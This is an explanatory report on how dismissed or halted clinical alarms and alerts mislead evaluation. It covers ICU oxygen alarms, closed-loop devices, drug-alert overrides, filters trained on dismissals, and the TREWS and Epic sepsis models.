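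Other errors make too many alarms look actionable. The records don't link a treatment to the alarm that prompted it, and the method labels each alarm separately, so a single increase in oxygen can cause ten alarms from the previous half hour to be labeled actionable. Klopfenstein and colleagues compared early results with patients' records, but did not validate the rules in a clinical setting or report an error rate against expert review.

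van Kekem (2025), in *Towards a Quieter ICU*, a master's thesis, applied a simpler version of the rules to 51,742 low-oxygen alarms in Leiden. Only 11.3 per cent counted as actionable, and in about two-thirds of these, staff had raised the concentration of oxygen. The thesis doesn't compare the labels with expert review either, and it acknowledges that staff may have missed alarms that needed action. It also cites a similar result, 9.2 per cent, from members of the Berlin team. But the agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right, because similar rules are likely to make similar errors.

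Staff also raise oxygen for reasons unrelated to an alarm. If they did so once every six hours on average, about 8 per cent of alarms would count as actionable by coincidence. The timing of treatments in Leiden suggests that not all of them were coincidences. Coincidental treatments should be spread evenly over the 30 minutes after an alarm, but half came within 8.2 minutes and only a quarter came after 16.3 minutes. Even if all the late treatments were coincidences, coincidences would make up at most about 55 per cent of the total (25 per cent × 30/13.7). On this rough estimate, at least 5 per cent of the alarms were followed by a treatment related to the patient's condition at the time.

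Patients' oxygen also fell further before the actionable alarms than before the others. This gives the labels some support, but staff could see the same readings. The difference shows that they tended to act when oxygen was low, which doesn't establish that they acted for the right patients.

Van de Ruit trained software on labels of this kind, which combined treatments with patterns in the vital signs and covered alarms from 26 children. The best model's balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was about 0.50, no better than guessing. Van de Ruit attributes this to labels made after the event, the small number of patients and the lack of clinical context.

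A failure like this can mean that the vital signs contain too little information or that the labels contain too many errors. Success would also have been ambiguous, because a model that predicted the labels perfectly would have learned when staff usually act, and so would miss the real emergencies that they usually miss.

### Devices that treat as well as warn

Van Kekem left out alarms from patients on adaptive ventilation, in which the ventilator adjusts its own settings. Labels based on later treatment don't work for such patients, because the machine may have dealt with the problem before a nurse could. The same difficulty arises with any *closed-loop* device, which measures the patient's condition and changes the treatment automatically. Examples include systems that control oxygen for premature babies and insulin for people with diabetes.

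Suppose babies on a ward have 100 drops in oxygen, 30 of which need treatment with extra oxygen. If nurses control the oxygen by hand, they need to act 30 times. If an automatic controller handles 27 of the 30 correctly, they need to act only three times. Counting nurses' actions would then make the drops look ten times less serious, though the babies are just as ill. Counting the controller's adjustments would not fix this, because the controller may respond to every small drop, including those that would have ended without help.

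A nurse who takes over from a controller is halting an automated process. She might do so because the controller is reacting too slowly, which may indicate that it is unsafe in some situation, though not necessarily the one in which patients are most ill. She might also do so because she is about to clear the baby's airway and wants to set the oxygen herself. If nurses took over for the three drops that the controller mishandled and for five planned procedures, a log without reasons would show eight takeovers, nearly three times the number of failures.

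A false reading that is harmless on a monitor can be dangerous in a closed loop. If a loose sensor shows an oxygen saturation of 75 per cent, the monitor sounds an alarm, and a nurse who has checked the baby can safely ignore it. A controller that acts on the same reading will give the baby extra oxygen, and too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes. McFarlane and colleagues credit closed-loop treatment with speed and low labour costs, but list false positives among its main risks. A hospital that used its record of dismissed alarms to decide which readings a controller could safely act on would class readings from loose sensors as harmless.

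To learn from takeovers, a hospital would need to record why the nurse took over, the patient's condition just beforehand and the settings she chose. If the controller keeps calculating in the background, as in the temporary interventions Herrmann recommends, analysts can compare its proposed settings with hers. If the settings are almost the same, the nurse probably took over for convenience or because she distrusted the device. If they differ widely, independent reviewers can judge which were better for the patient.

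## Prescribing alerts: are the ones most often dismissed harmless?

Prescribing software reverses the usual roles, because it interrupts a person's decision. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another, exceed a safe dose or set off an allergy, the software shows an alert. The doctor can change or cancel the order, or dismiss the alert and proceed. Doctors complain of far too many alerts, so hospitals look for some to turn off. The obvious candidates are the ones doctors dismiss most often, but turning them off is safe only if doctors dismiss them because the danger is small.

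### How often doctors dismiss alerts

The dismissal rates of 49 to 96 per cent mentioned earlier come from a 2006 review that van der Sijs (2009) reprinted in her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The main exception was alerts for serious overdoses, of which doctors dismissed only about a quarter. At one hospital, the share of allergy alerts dismissed rose from about 50 to 75 per cent over five years.

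Two recent reviews pooled dismissal rates for drug interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the average at 79.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put it at 90 per cent (85 to 95). Nearly all the variation between the 16 studies in the second review reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

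Neither average measures how many dismissals were mistakes. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of dismissals that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

Hospitals have come to expect high dismissal rates. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who use, design or oversee alerts at a Boston hospital. A member of the information systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20 per cent of the time.

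### Which alerts would doctors turn off?

In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) tested whether doctors think they could do without the most frequently dismissed alerts. In October 2005, doctors at a general hospital in Rotterdam dismissed 3,089 alerts, of which 1,963 concerned interactions between drugs. The researchers selected 24 interaction alerts that had been dismissed about ten or more times each, excluding those about the timing of doses and those without a full seriousness rating. These 24 accounted for 72 per cent of the interaction dismissals.

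The researchers showed screenshots of the alerts to six internists, six cardiologists, six surgeons and six hospital pharmacists. They asked each person whether the hospital could turn off the alert on every ward without making patients less safe. Of the 576 answers, 145 (25 per cent) favoured turning the alert off. No alert got more than 13 of the 24 votes for turning it off. The table shows the four alerts that doctors dismissed most often, followed by two others that half the group would have turned off.

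| Alert | Dismissals in the month | Would turn it off (of 24) | Official seriousness (A lowest, F highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ACE inhibitor (for blood pressure) with a diuretic** | 312 | 7 | D |
| **Selective beta-blocker with insulin** | 160 | 13 | B |
| **Two drugs that lengthen the QT interval** | 154 | 0 | E |
| **ACE inhibitor with a potassium-saving diuretic** | 112 | 9 | F |
| **Blood thinner with a heart-rhythm drug** | 47 | 12 | D |
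| **Beta-blocker with an anti-inflammatory painkiller** | 37 | 12 | C |

The QT interval is the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover in each heartbeat, as recorded on an electrocardiogram (ECG). If it becomes too long, the heart can fall into a dangerous rhythm. Doctors dismissed the QT alert about five times a day, but nobody would have turned it off.

Turning off the three most dismissed alerts would have prevented 626 of the 1,963 interaction dismissals (32 per cent), but the hospital would have lost the QT alert. Turning off the three alerts that at least half the group was willing to lose would have prevented 244 (12 per cent).

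The more often doctors had dismissed an alert, the more of the group said they would turn it off (a moderate correlation of 0.44). The votes did not correlate with the official seriousness rating. But each screenshot displayed the number of dismissals, which may have influenced the answers, although people seldom mentioned it. The log also omitted alerts that doctors obeyed, so it gives counts of dismissals rather than rates. An alert for a very common combination could top the list even if doctors obeyed it more often than most alerts.

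### Reasons for keeping an alert

People who wanted to keep an alert most often said that the interaction was serious (115 times), that doctors might not know about it (104) or that the alert gave useful advice (95). In another 25 answers, they pointed out that different specialties prescribe the two drugs. For example, an internist who knows beta-blockers well may be unfamiliar with the prostate drug a urologist has added.

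People who wanted to turn an alert off usually gave reasons other than the drug combination being harmless. They called it "not serious" 41 times, but more often said that everyone knew about it (57) or that staff already monitored its effects (47). They also said that doctors combined the drugs on purpose (38) or that the alert required no action (33).

A doctor can therefore dismiss an alert about a real danger because another precaution already guards against it. Some blood pressure drugs, for example, can raise potassium to a level that disturbs the heartbeat. Internists and cardiologists routinely measured their patients' potassium and often wanted to turn off alerts about this risk, while surgeons did not measure it regularly and wanted to keep them. A dismissal rate for the whole hospital would combine wards where the alert is redundant with wards where it may be the only safeguard.

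A doctor who knows about a drug interaction may still overlook it when prescribing. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite a British study in which 57 per cent of prescribing errors occurred when doctors had the right plan but failed to carry it out, because they were busy or somebody had interrupted them. An alert can help with such slips even when the doctor already knows the information in it.

### What happened after doctors dismissed the QT alert

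A doctor who prescribes two QT-lengthening drugs should usually record an ECG afterwards. In another chapter of her thesis, van der Sijs followed 168 patients whose doctors had dismissed the QT alert. Only 25 per cent had an ECG within a week, and 33 per cent within a month.

ECGs from before and after the new prescription were available for 49 patients. In 31 per cent, the QT interval had lengthened by more than 60 milliseconds or exceeded 500 milliseconds, either of which suggests a higher risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The interval lengthened by an average of 31 milliseconds, whereas it shortened by an average of 4 milliseconds in comparison patients, who took only one QT-prolonging drug.

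Doctors tended to record ECGs for patients with more risk factors, so the figure of 31 per cent is probably too high for patients who didn't have one. But even if none of those other 119 patients had a worrying change, about 9 per cent of all 168 did. A long QT interval is a warning sign, not an injury. The heart drug amiodarone, for example, often lengthens it past 500 milliseconds but rarely causes the dangerous rhythm. In the study, doctors often dismissed this alert without checking for the danger, which was sometimes present.

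Doctors at the same hospital also dismissed alerts about drugs that patients should take hours apart, such as iron and certain antibiotics. The software let them stop the old order, cancel the new one or dismiss the alert, but had no button for changing the time. In 17 per cent of the cases that the researchers could evaluate, the doctor had already entered suitable times, but the alert appeared anyway and the log recorded a dismissal.

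Most of the other dismissals were mistakes, but nurses corrected many of them. Across all wards in autumn 2006, doctors prescribed 83 per cent of these combinations at the wrong interval, while patients received 47 per cent that way. Counting only what patients received would therefore have underestimated how often doctors were wrong to dismiss the alert.

### Judging dismissals against patients' charts

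Doctors can dismiss two types of alert about equally often, even though the dismissals are appropriate far more often for one type than for the other. In an outpatient study of two million drug orders, doctors dismissed 53 per cent of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers read the charts for 600 dismissals and judged 53 per cent appropriate. Doctors dismissed 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts advising a change because of poor kidney function. The reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy dismissals appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney dismissals.

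Doctors therefore wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. The dismissal rates don't show this difference. A similar review at a 793-bed teaching hospital found the same pattern among inpatients. Doctors there dismissed 73 per cent of alerts, and reviewers judged about 60 per cent of the dismissals appropriate. They judged 96.5 per cent of dismissals appropriate for allergy alerts and 2.2 per cent for kidney alerts.

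Other researchers have judged dismissals of kidney alerts less harshly. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors dismissed 78 per cent of these alerts, and that reviewers judged 29 per cent of sampled dismissals appropriate. In most of the appropriate dismissals, the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was fluctuating.

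Judgments about dismissed drug interaction alerts vary even more. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of dismissals judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but they were applying the same written criteria and would agree just as closely if those criteria were too strict.

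Some evidence suggests that often-dismissed alerts are mostly noise. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* studied 20 drugs whose alerts emergency department doctors frequently dismissed. Reviewers considered only 28 of 382 alerts for these drugs (7.3 per cent) clinically relevant. A hospital with similar alerts could remove many of them at little risk. But the researchers chose these drugs because they expected frequently dismissed alerts to be less relevant, and they did not compare them with rarely dismissed alerts. If only 7 per cent of rarely dismissed alerts were also relevant, dismissal rates would not help a hospital choose which alerts to remove.

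Even when most dismissals are sound, the rest can involve serious risks. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 dismissals by the 62 primary care clinicians who dismissed interaction alerts most often, and judged 68 per cent appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure (28.5 per cent) and serotonin syndrome (21.5 per cent), a potentially fatal reaction to too much serotonin activity.

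### Inappropriate dismissals and injuries

A dismissal is inappropriate if the doctor should have acted on the alert, whether or not the patient comes to harm. Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020) measured both inappropriate dismissals and harm in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*. Over a year at an American academic health centre, clinicians dismissed 96 per cent of 16,011 alerts for high-priority interactions. They dismissed 87 per cent of the alerts in the most severe group, which consisted of drug combinations that an earlier system had blocked outright.

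The researchers reviewed all 193 dismissals in the most severe group and a sample of 371 others. They judged one of the 193 appropriate, compared with 69 per cent of the sample. Their overall figure of 45.4 per cent overrepresents the most severe group, because they reviewed every dismissal in that group but only about one in 40 of the rest. If the sample was representative, about 68 per cent of all dismissals were appropriate.

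Patients received the drug after 423 of the reviewed dismissals, and reviewers found 29 cases of harm from a drug. Edrees and colleagues report a rate of 5.1 cases per 100 dismissals, including dismissals after which the patient never received the drug. Among patients who received it, the rate was 9.4 per cent after inappropriate dismissals and 4.3 per cent after appropriate ones.

These rates correspond to about 20 and 9 cases of harm. Reviewers found no harm from more than nine in ten of the inappropriate dismissals, and nearly a third of the harm followed dismissals they considered appropriate. A patient can be harmed even when the doctor was right to accept the risk, for example because no better drug existed.

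The gap was wider in six intensive care units, where definite or potential harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate dismissals and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. By contrast, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no harm after 43 dismissed alerts for drug combinations that doctors should never prescribe. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

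None of these figures shows how much harm the alerts could have prevented. Researchers would also need to know what happened to similar patients whose doctors obeyed the alert. In one older study that van der Sijs reviewed, harm followed 2.5 per cent of dismissals, and reviewers thought it preventable in 0.8 per cent of all dismissals. In another, harm followed 6 per cent of dismissals, and reviewers thought none of it preventable.

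### When the alert itself is faulty

Doctors and nurses also dismiss alerts that appear at the wrong time or go to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in the first half of 2023. It left out allergy and interaction alerts. Eleven of the remaining alerts produced nearly half of all dismissals.

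One of the 11 alerts prompted nurses to request a specialist assessment for patients with suicidal thoughts. It appeared 141,431 times in six months, and nurses dismissed it 98 per cent of the time. Suicidal thoughts are dangerous, and a panel of experts at the clinic attributed the dismissals to the alert's design. The alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list rather than the reason for admission, so it could appear for someone with a history of depression who had come in for something else. It also appeared after the nurse had already completed a suicide assessment, and it had no button for taking action. Nurses who arranged help another way may therefore have been counted as dismissing it.

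Dismissals of another alert rose sharply in April 2023. The alert warned staff that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. A technical team found no error in its logic and no recent change to it, but the clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19 and now required masks only around high-risk patients.

Most of the extra dismissals came from one site, where many nurses were new and infection rules were more complicated than elsewhere. The alert had at first produced a list for infection-control staff, and bedside nurses felt such monitoring was not their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff alone. If the clinic had turned the alert off because of the dismissals, it would have lost a useful list.

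In both cases the high count led the clinic to a badly designed alert, but the clinic could not tell from the count whether to remove the alert or repair it. To decide, somebody had to find out what the alert was for and why staff ignored it.

### What recorded reasons add

Many systems prompt doctors for a reason when they dismiss an alert. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected these reasons from ten American sites for *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019). Doctors at those sites dismissed 91 per cent of 3.1 million interaction alerts in 2016. The sites offered 177 different reasons in total, with 3 at some sites and 100 at another.

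| Type of reason | Share of recorded reasons |
|---|---|
| **Will monitor or take precautions** | 40% |
| **Not clinically significant** | 20% |
| **Benefit outweighs risk** | 18% |
| **Patient tolerated the drugs before** | 6% |
| **Dose adjusted** | 5% |
| **Unrelated to drug interactions** | 4% |

Most of these dismissals are not evidence that the drug combination was harmless. Only about a fifth of the recorded reasons amount to saying that the alert was wrong or unimportant. Doctors who say that they will monitor the patient, or that the benefit outweighs the risk, accept that there is a risk. In nearly 12,000 cases logged as dismissals, doctors agreed with the alert, for instance by saying that they would stop the other drug.

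However, the reasons are not very reliable. Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with interactions. Doctors could explain that the patient was not pregnant, for example, because many sites used one list for every kind of alert. Wright and colleagues suspect that some people pick the first reason or a random one. The totals also depend heavily on one site, which required a reason for every dismissal and supplied two-thirds of the data, so the wording of its list may account for much of the pattern.

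A promise to monitor is also easy to forget. At nearly every site, a doctor who promised to monitor had to order the test separately. In Rotterdam, where doctors did not have to give a reason, three-quarters of patients had no ECG within a week of the dismissed QT alert. But some doctors do act after dismissing an alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that they may stop one of the drugs or order an ECG. In its survey, 88 per cent of respondents rated the alerts at least moderately useful, despite high dismissal rates.

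Even when clinicians give a clear reason for dismissing an alert, how often the dismissal is appropriate can depend on the type of alert. At one hospital, reviewers checked dismissals that clinicians had explained by calling the alert inaccurate. They judged 40 of 48 dismissals of allergy alerts appropriate, but none of the 15 dismissals of interaction alerts.

### False allergy alerts

The best evidence about which alerts are false may come from sources other than the log of dismissals. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers dismissed 98.9 per cent of them. The prescribed drug was itself on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7 per cent of alerts, and in the rest it was related to a listed drug.

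Masud and colleagues found that in 70 per cent of allergy alerts the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52 per cent the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. They conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52 and 70 per cent of its allergy alerts. The lower figure seems safer, since a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't show that the patient tolerated the drug, so somebody would have to check that no reaction followed.

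The dismissals could not have identified these alerts, because the dismissal rate hardly varied with the danger. Prescribers dismissed 98.9 per cent of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8 per cent when there was no record of this. They dismissed 98.5 per cent when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9 per cent when it was not.

The recorded reasons were no better. The most common, at 43 per cent, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", though the alerts were about allergies. Only 0.4 per cent of dismissals cited incorrect allergy information. Physicians told the researchers informally that they expect false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default, to get past them. Some false alerts come from poor records. A doctor told Khan and Schnipper that staff had long ago entered itching, a common side effect of opioids,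 as an allergy, so every opioid order triggers the alert.

### Filters trained on past dismissals

Some developers use machine learning to predict which alerts a doctor will dismiss, and hide those alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that filters that learn each prescriber's habits have worked in single-site studies.

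The argument for such filters is reasonable. If a doctor is certain to dismiss an alert, hiding it saves time and leaves the prescription unchanged. Doctors with fewer interruptions may also read the remaining alerts more carefully. Filtering works best for alerts that are plainly useless.

But a filter that predicts dismissals well may be poor at recognising harmless alerts. At the Alabama hospital, a filter that hid every allergy alert would have predicted the doctor's response correctly 98.9 per cent of the time. It would also have hidden about 8,100 alerts for patients with a potentially life-threatening reaction on record. The outpatient figures for allergy and kidney alerts show the same problem:

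| Per 100 alerts | Allergy | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors accept** | 23 | 22 |
| **Doctors dismiss appropriately** | 71 | 9 |
| **Doctors dismiss inappropriately** | 6 | 69 |
| **Filter's success at predicting dismissal, if it hides them all** | 77% | 78% |
| **Most useful warnings it could hide** | 29 | 91 |

The last row assumes that doctors were right to accept every alert they accepted. A filter trained only on the type of alert and the doctor's response would treat the two types almost identically, although hiding the kidney alerts could remove three times as many useful warnings as hiding the other type. More data on dismissals would not help, because the data include the doctors' mistakes. Masud and colleagues likewise warn that filters that rely on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions.

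Hiding an alert can do harm even if doctors ignore it. A clearer message, or a button that corrected the dose, might have persuaded some doctors to act on the 69 kidney alerts they wrongly dismissed, and once an alert is hidden nobody has a reason to improve it. Hiding an alert can also remove a second safeguard. In Rotterdam, the pharmacy routinely reviewed dismissed alerts, so a pharmacist could catch a mistake that the doctor had let through.

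Filters that learn individual habits would also silence the most alerts for the people who dismiss the most, even if those people's judgement is no better than others'. In the study of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, 40 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and dismissed 90.5 per cent of them, compared with an average of 70 per cent among the others. The most frequent dismissers made appropriate decisions slightly less often than other people.

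Developers can instead train filters on facts about the patient. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes systems that use earlier tolerance of a drug and the severity of the recorded reaction. One outperformed ordinary rules, though only on invented patients. Another approach replaces the old alerts altogether. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a machine-learning system called MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules, and its alerts were five times as likely to be clinically relevant. In a study at two Boston hospitals, reviewers judged about 80 per cent of a sample of its alerts clinically valid. These results do not measure how many dangers the system misses, which would require checking prescriptions that set off no alert.

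A hospital can test any filter by asking pharmacists to judge a random sample of the alerts it hides. The hospital would need a separate sample for each type of alert, because a filter that is safe for allergy alerts could still hide most of the useful warnings about kidneys.

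## When stopping the process hides the danger

A successful halt prevents the harm that would have proved it right, so looking at what happened to the patients can't confirm that the halt was needed. Patient outcomes are more informative when a doctor dismisses an alert, because the prescription goes ahead and any harm can follow, as it did after some of the dismissed drug alerts.

Take a new pair of conditions, A and B. If nobody intervenes, A harms 40 per cent of patients and B harms 10 per cent. Staff halt the process in 90 per cent of A's episodes and 20 per cent of B's, and in both conditions a halt averts 95 per cent of the harm. If staff are no more likely to halt one episode of a condition than another, then

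observed harm = harm if left alone × (1 − halt rate × share of harm averted)

A: 0.40 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 5.8 per cent

B: 0.10 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.95) = 8.1 per cent

| Patients harmed per 1,000 episodes | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| **If nobody halts** | 400 | 100 |
| **With the current halts** | 58 | 81 |
| **Extra harm if the halts stop** | 342 | 19 |

Condition A is the more dangerous of the two, but its outcomes make it look safer. A hospital that went by outcomes would therefore retire A's alarm first. If staff then stopped halting the process, 342 more patients in every 1,000 would be injured. The hospital could have ranked the two conditions correctly from the halt rates alone.

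An analyst who knew what share of the harm a halt averts could calculate the true figures, but the record doesn't include that share. If she assumed it was 30 per cent, she would estimate the danger at 7.9 per cent for A and 8.6 per cent for B. She can be sure that A is worse only if she knows the share is above about 38 per cent.

She could look only at the episodes that staff let run. That works in this example, because 40 of the 100 such episodes in condition A end in harm. But real supervisors don't choose at random which episodes to halt. Suppose they let the 100 safest-looking episodes run, and only five of those cause harm. The harm rate among these is then 5 per cent, and the rate for the whole condition falls to 2.5 per cent. The better the staff are at choosing, the safer the condition looks. Expert review of a random sample avoids the problem only if the experts can tell from the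 patient's state before the halt what would have happened without it.

### Risk scores trained on treated patients

Software that learns to predict harm from past outcomes can make the same mistake. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) describes a group of very sick patients whom staff always treat in time. These patients never suffer the predicted event, so the software gives their symptoms a low risk score. If staff later rely on the score, they may leave such patients untreated.

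Dyagilev and Saria demonstrated this with an invented disease. Temperature tends to rise in half of the simulated patients, and white blood cell count tends to rise in the other half. Each measurement has ten levels, and a patient who reaches the tenth dies. At levels six to nine, the patient may receive a treatment that brings the measurement back to normal. The researchers trained an ordinary statistical model (logistic regression) on 1,000 patients to predict death, then tested it on 1,000 others under different treatment habits.

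The table gives each score's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The percentages are the chance of treatment at each time step while the measurement is at a severe level.

| Treatment in the training data | Treatment in the test | Ordinary score | Ranking scores |
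|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 and 0.974 |
| High temperature, 10% | None | 0.963 | 0.974 and 0.981 |
| High temperature, 30% | None | 0.769 | 0.973 and 0.981 |
| High temperature, 30% | High white cell count, 30% | 0.510 | 0.978 and 0.996 |

In the last row, the ordinary score was no better than guessing. It rated a high temperature as fairly safe because staff had treated high temperatures in the data it learned from, but nobody treated them in the test.

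The ranking scores in the last column do not learn from deaths. Dyagilev and Saria reasoned that experts find it hard to put a number on how ill a patient is but easy to say which of two patients is worse. Their method takes many such pairs and looks for a formula that puts the sicker state higher by a clear margin. For each pair, the penalty in the simplest version is

max(0, 1 − (score of sicker state − score of milder state))

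The penalty is 0 if the sicker state scores 3 and the milder one 1, and 3 if the scores are reversed. A further penalty grows with the square of how fast a patient's score changes, because a disease such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, does not come and go within minutes. Treatment that prevents a death doesn't change which patient looked worse beforehand, so the ranking still holds when treatment habits change.

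This result holds only if the comparisons are correct. In the simulation they always were, because they came from the same measurements that determined who died. Real experts could share a ward's mistaken belief that some condition is mild, and the score would then reproduce that mistake.

Dyagilev and Saria also trained their scores on records of 16,234 intensive care patients in Boston. They generated the pairs automatically from a guideline that divides sepsis into stages. The better of their two scores put 94.6 per cent of new pairs in the right order, compared with 68 per cent for APACHE II, a standard severity score. It predicted septic shock about as well as a model trained directly on that outcome (AUCs of 0.878 and 0.864). But they tested it on patients from the same hospital, so the evidence that it still works when treatment changes comes from the simulation. The pairs also depended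 partly on clinicians' behaviour, because a patient could reach the guideline's more serious stages only if the record contained the word "sepsis" or "septic" or a code for infection.

### The TREWS sepsis study

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerts staff at five Johns Hopkins hospitals when a patient may have sepsis. Clinicians can open the alert and record whether they agree. A study covered 590,736 monitored patients and analysed 6,877 who had sepsis and whose alert appeared before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 61 per cent of these 6,877 patients. After adjustment for symptoms and severity of illness, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours than among the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

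In this study, clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and their reasons may have had a lot to do with who would survive. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, therefore rates the study at serious risk of confounding. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls it a trial that showed reduced mortality, although nobody assigned alerts to be confirmed or not.

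At these hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert for septic patients who lacked the usual symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. Such patients are harder to diagnose and may be harder to save. The adjustment can account only for recorded differences, not for what a clinician saw at the bedside but didn't write down.

The 3.3-point reduction was 18.7 per cent in relative terms, which implies mortality of about 14.3 per cent with a prompt confirmation and 17.6 per cent without one. If confirming an alert had no effect, an unrecorded complication that raised the risk of death from 12 to 22 per cent could produce the whole gap, but only if it affected 23 per cent of patients with prompt confirmations and 56 per cent of the others. The adjustment would have to miss this very uneven split, so part of the benefit may well be real, although a milder imbalance could still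 account for much of the gap.

Confirming an alert could plausibly save lives by leading to earlier treatment. Patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed had their first antibiotic ordered 1.85 hours sooner, by adjusted median. But a doctor who already suspects sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, and she might have ordered them just as early without the alert.

The comparison group included patients whose alerts were dismissed by a clinician, left unopened, or confirmed after more than three hours, so the 3.3-point figure does not measure the harm from dismissals alone.

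The study also provides little evidence about dismissals in general, because its analysis included only patients with sepsis, for whom every dismissal was a mistake. Over the system's first two years, clinicians recorded a judgement for 28,243 patients with an alert and did not confirm the alert for 17,599 of them. Only about 2,200 of those (13 per cent) met the criteria for sepsis in retrospect. By that standard, roughly seven dismissals in eight were right, and the mortality analysis excluded all of these. A hospital that told its staff to confirm every alert, hoping to lower mortality by 3.3 points, would give antibiotics to many patients without sepsis, and the study did not measure how that would affect them.

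### The Epic sepsis model

An alert can also look accurate because it repeats what clinicians already suspect. Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic health record software, includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The scores are based on the patient's record, which includes the tests and drugs that doctors order once they suspect an infection.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9 per cent involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score, then repeated the calculation without the scores produced after certain events.

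| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All, until discharge** | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| **Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis** | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| **Before any sign of treatment as well** | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Patients the model flagged before any of these orders were about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient in the hospital.

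Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Part of the fall occurs because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, when there is less to go on. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. When they left out scores from after the first sign of treatment, the comparison model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this evidence, reliance on clinicians' orders explains perhaps 0.06 of the 0.15 drop in Epic's AUC.

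News reports and commentaries often misstate these figures. Mirugwe writes that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases, but 0.87 is the model's AUC. It flagged at most 79 per cent of sepsis cases.

Kamran and colleagues do not say which version of Epic's model they studied, but they describe a logistic regression whose scores date from 2018 to 2020. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) lists the result of 0.47 among reports on Epic's first model. The second version is built from decision trees instead, so the Michigan result may not apply to it.

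Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area without showing staff its scores. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour. They did not test the model using only scores from before the first sign of treatment, so their study doesn't show whether the second version also depends on clinicians' suspicion.

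A doctor's suspicion can affect whether a patient is recorded as having sepsis, as well as the patient's alert score. Under the definition that Tuttle and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis only if staff have ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's condition has worsened. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and never orders antibiotics, the patient doesn't count as a case of sepsis, and the dismissal is counted as correct.

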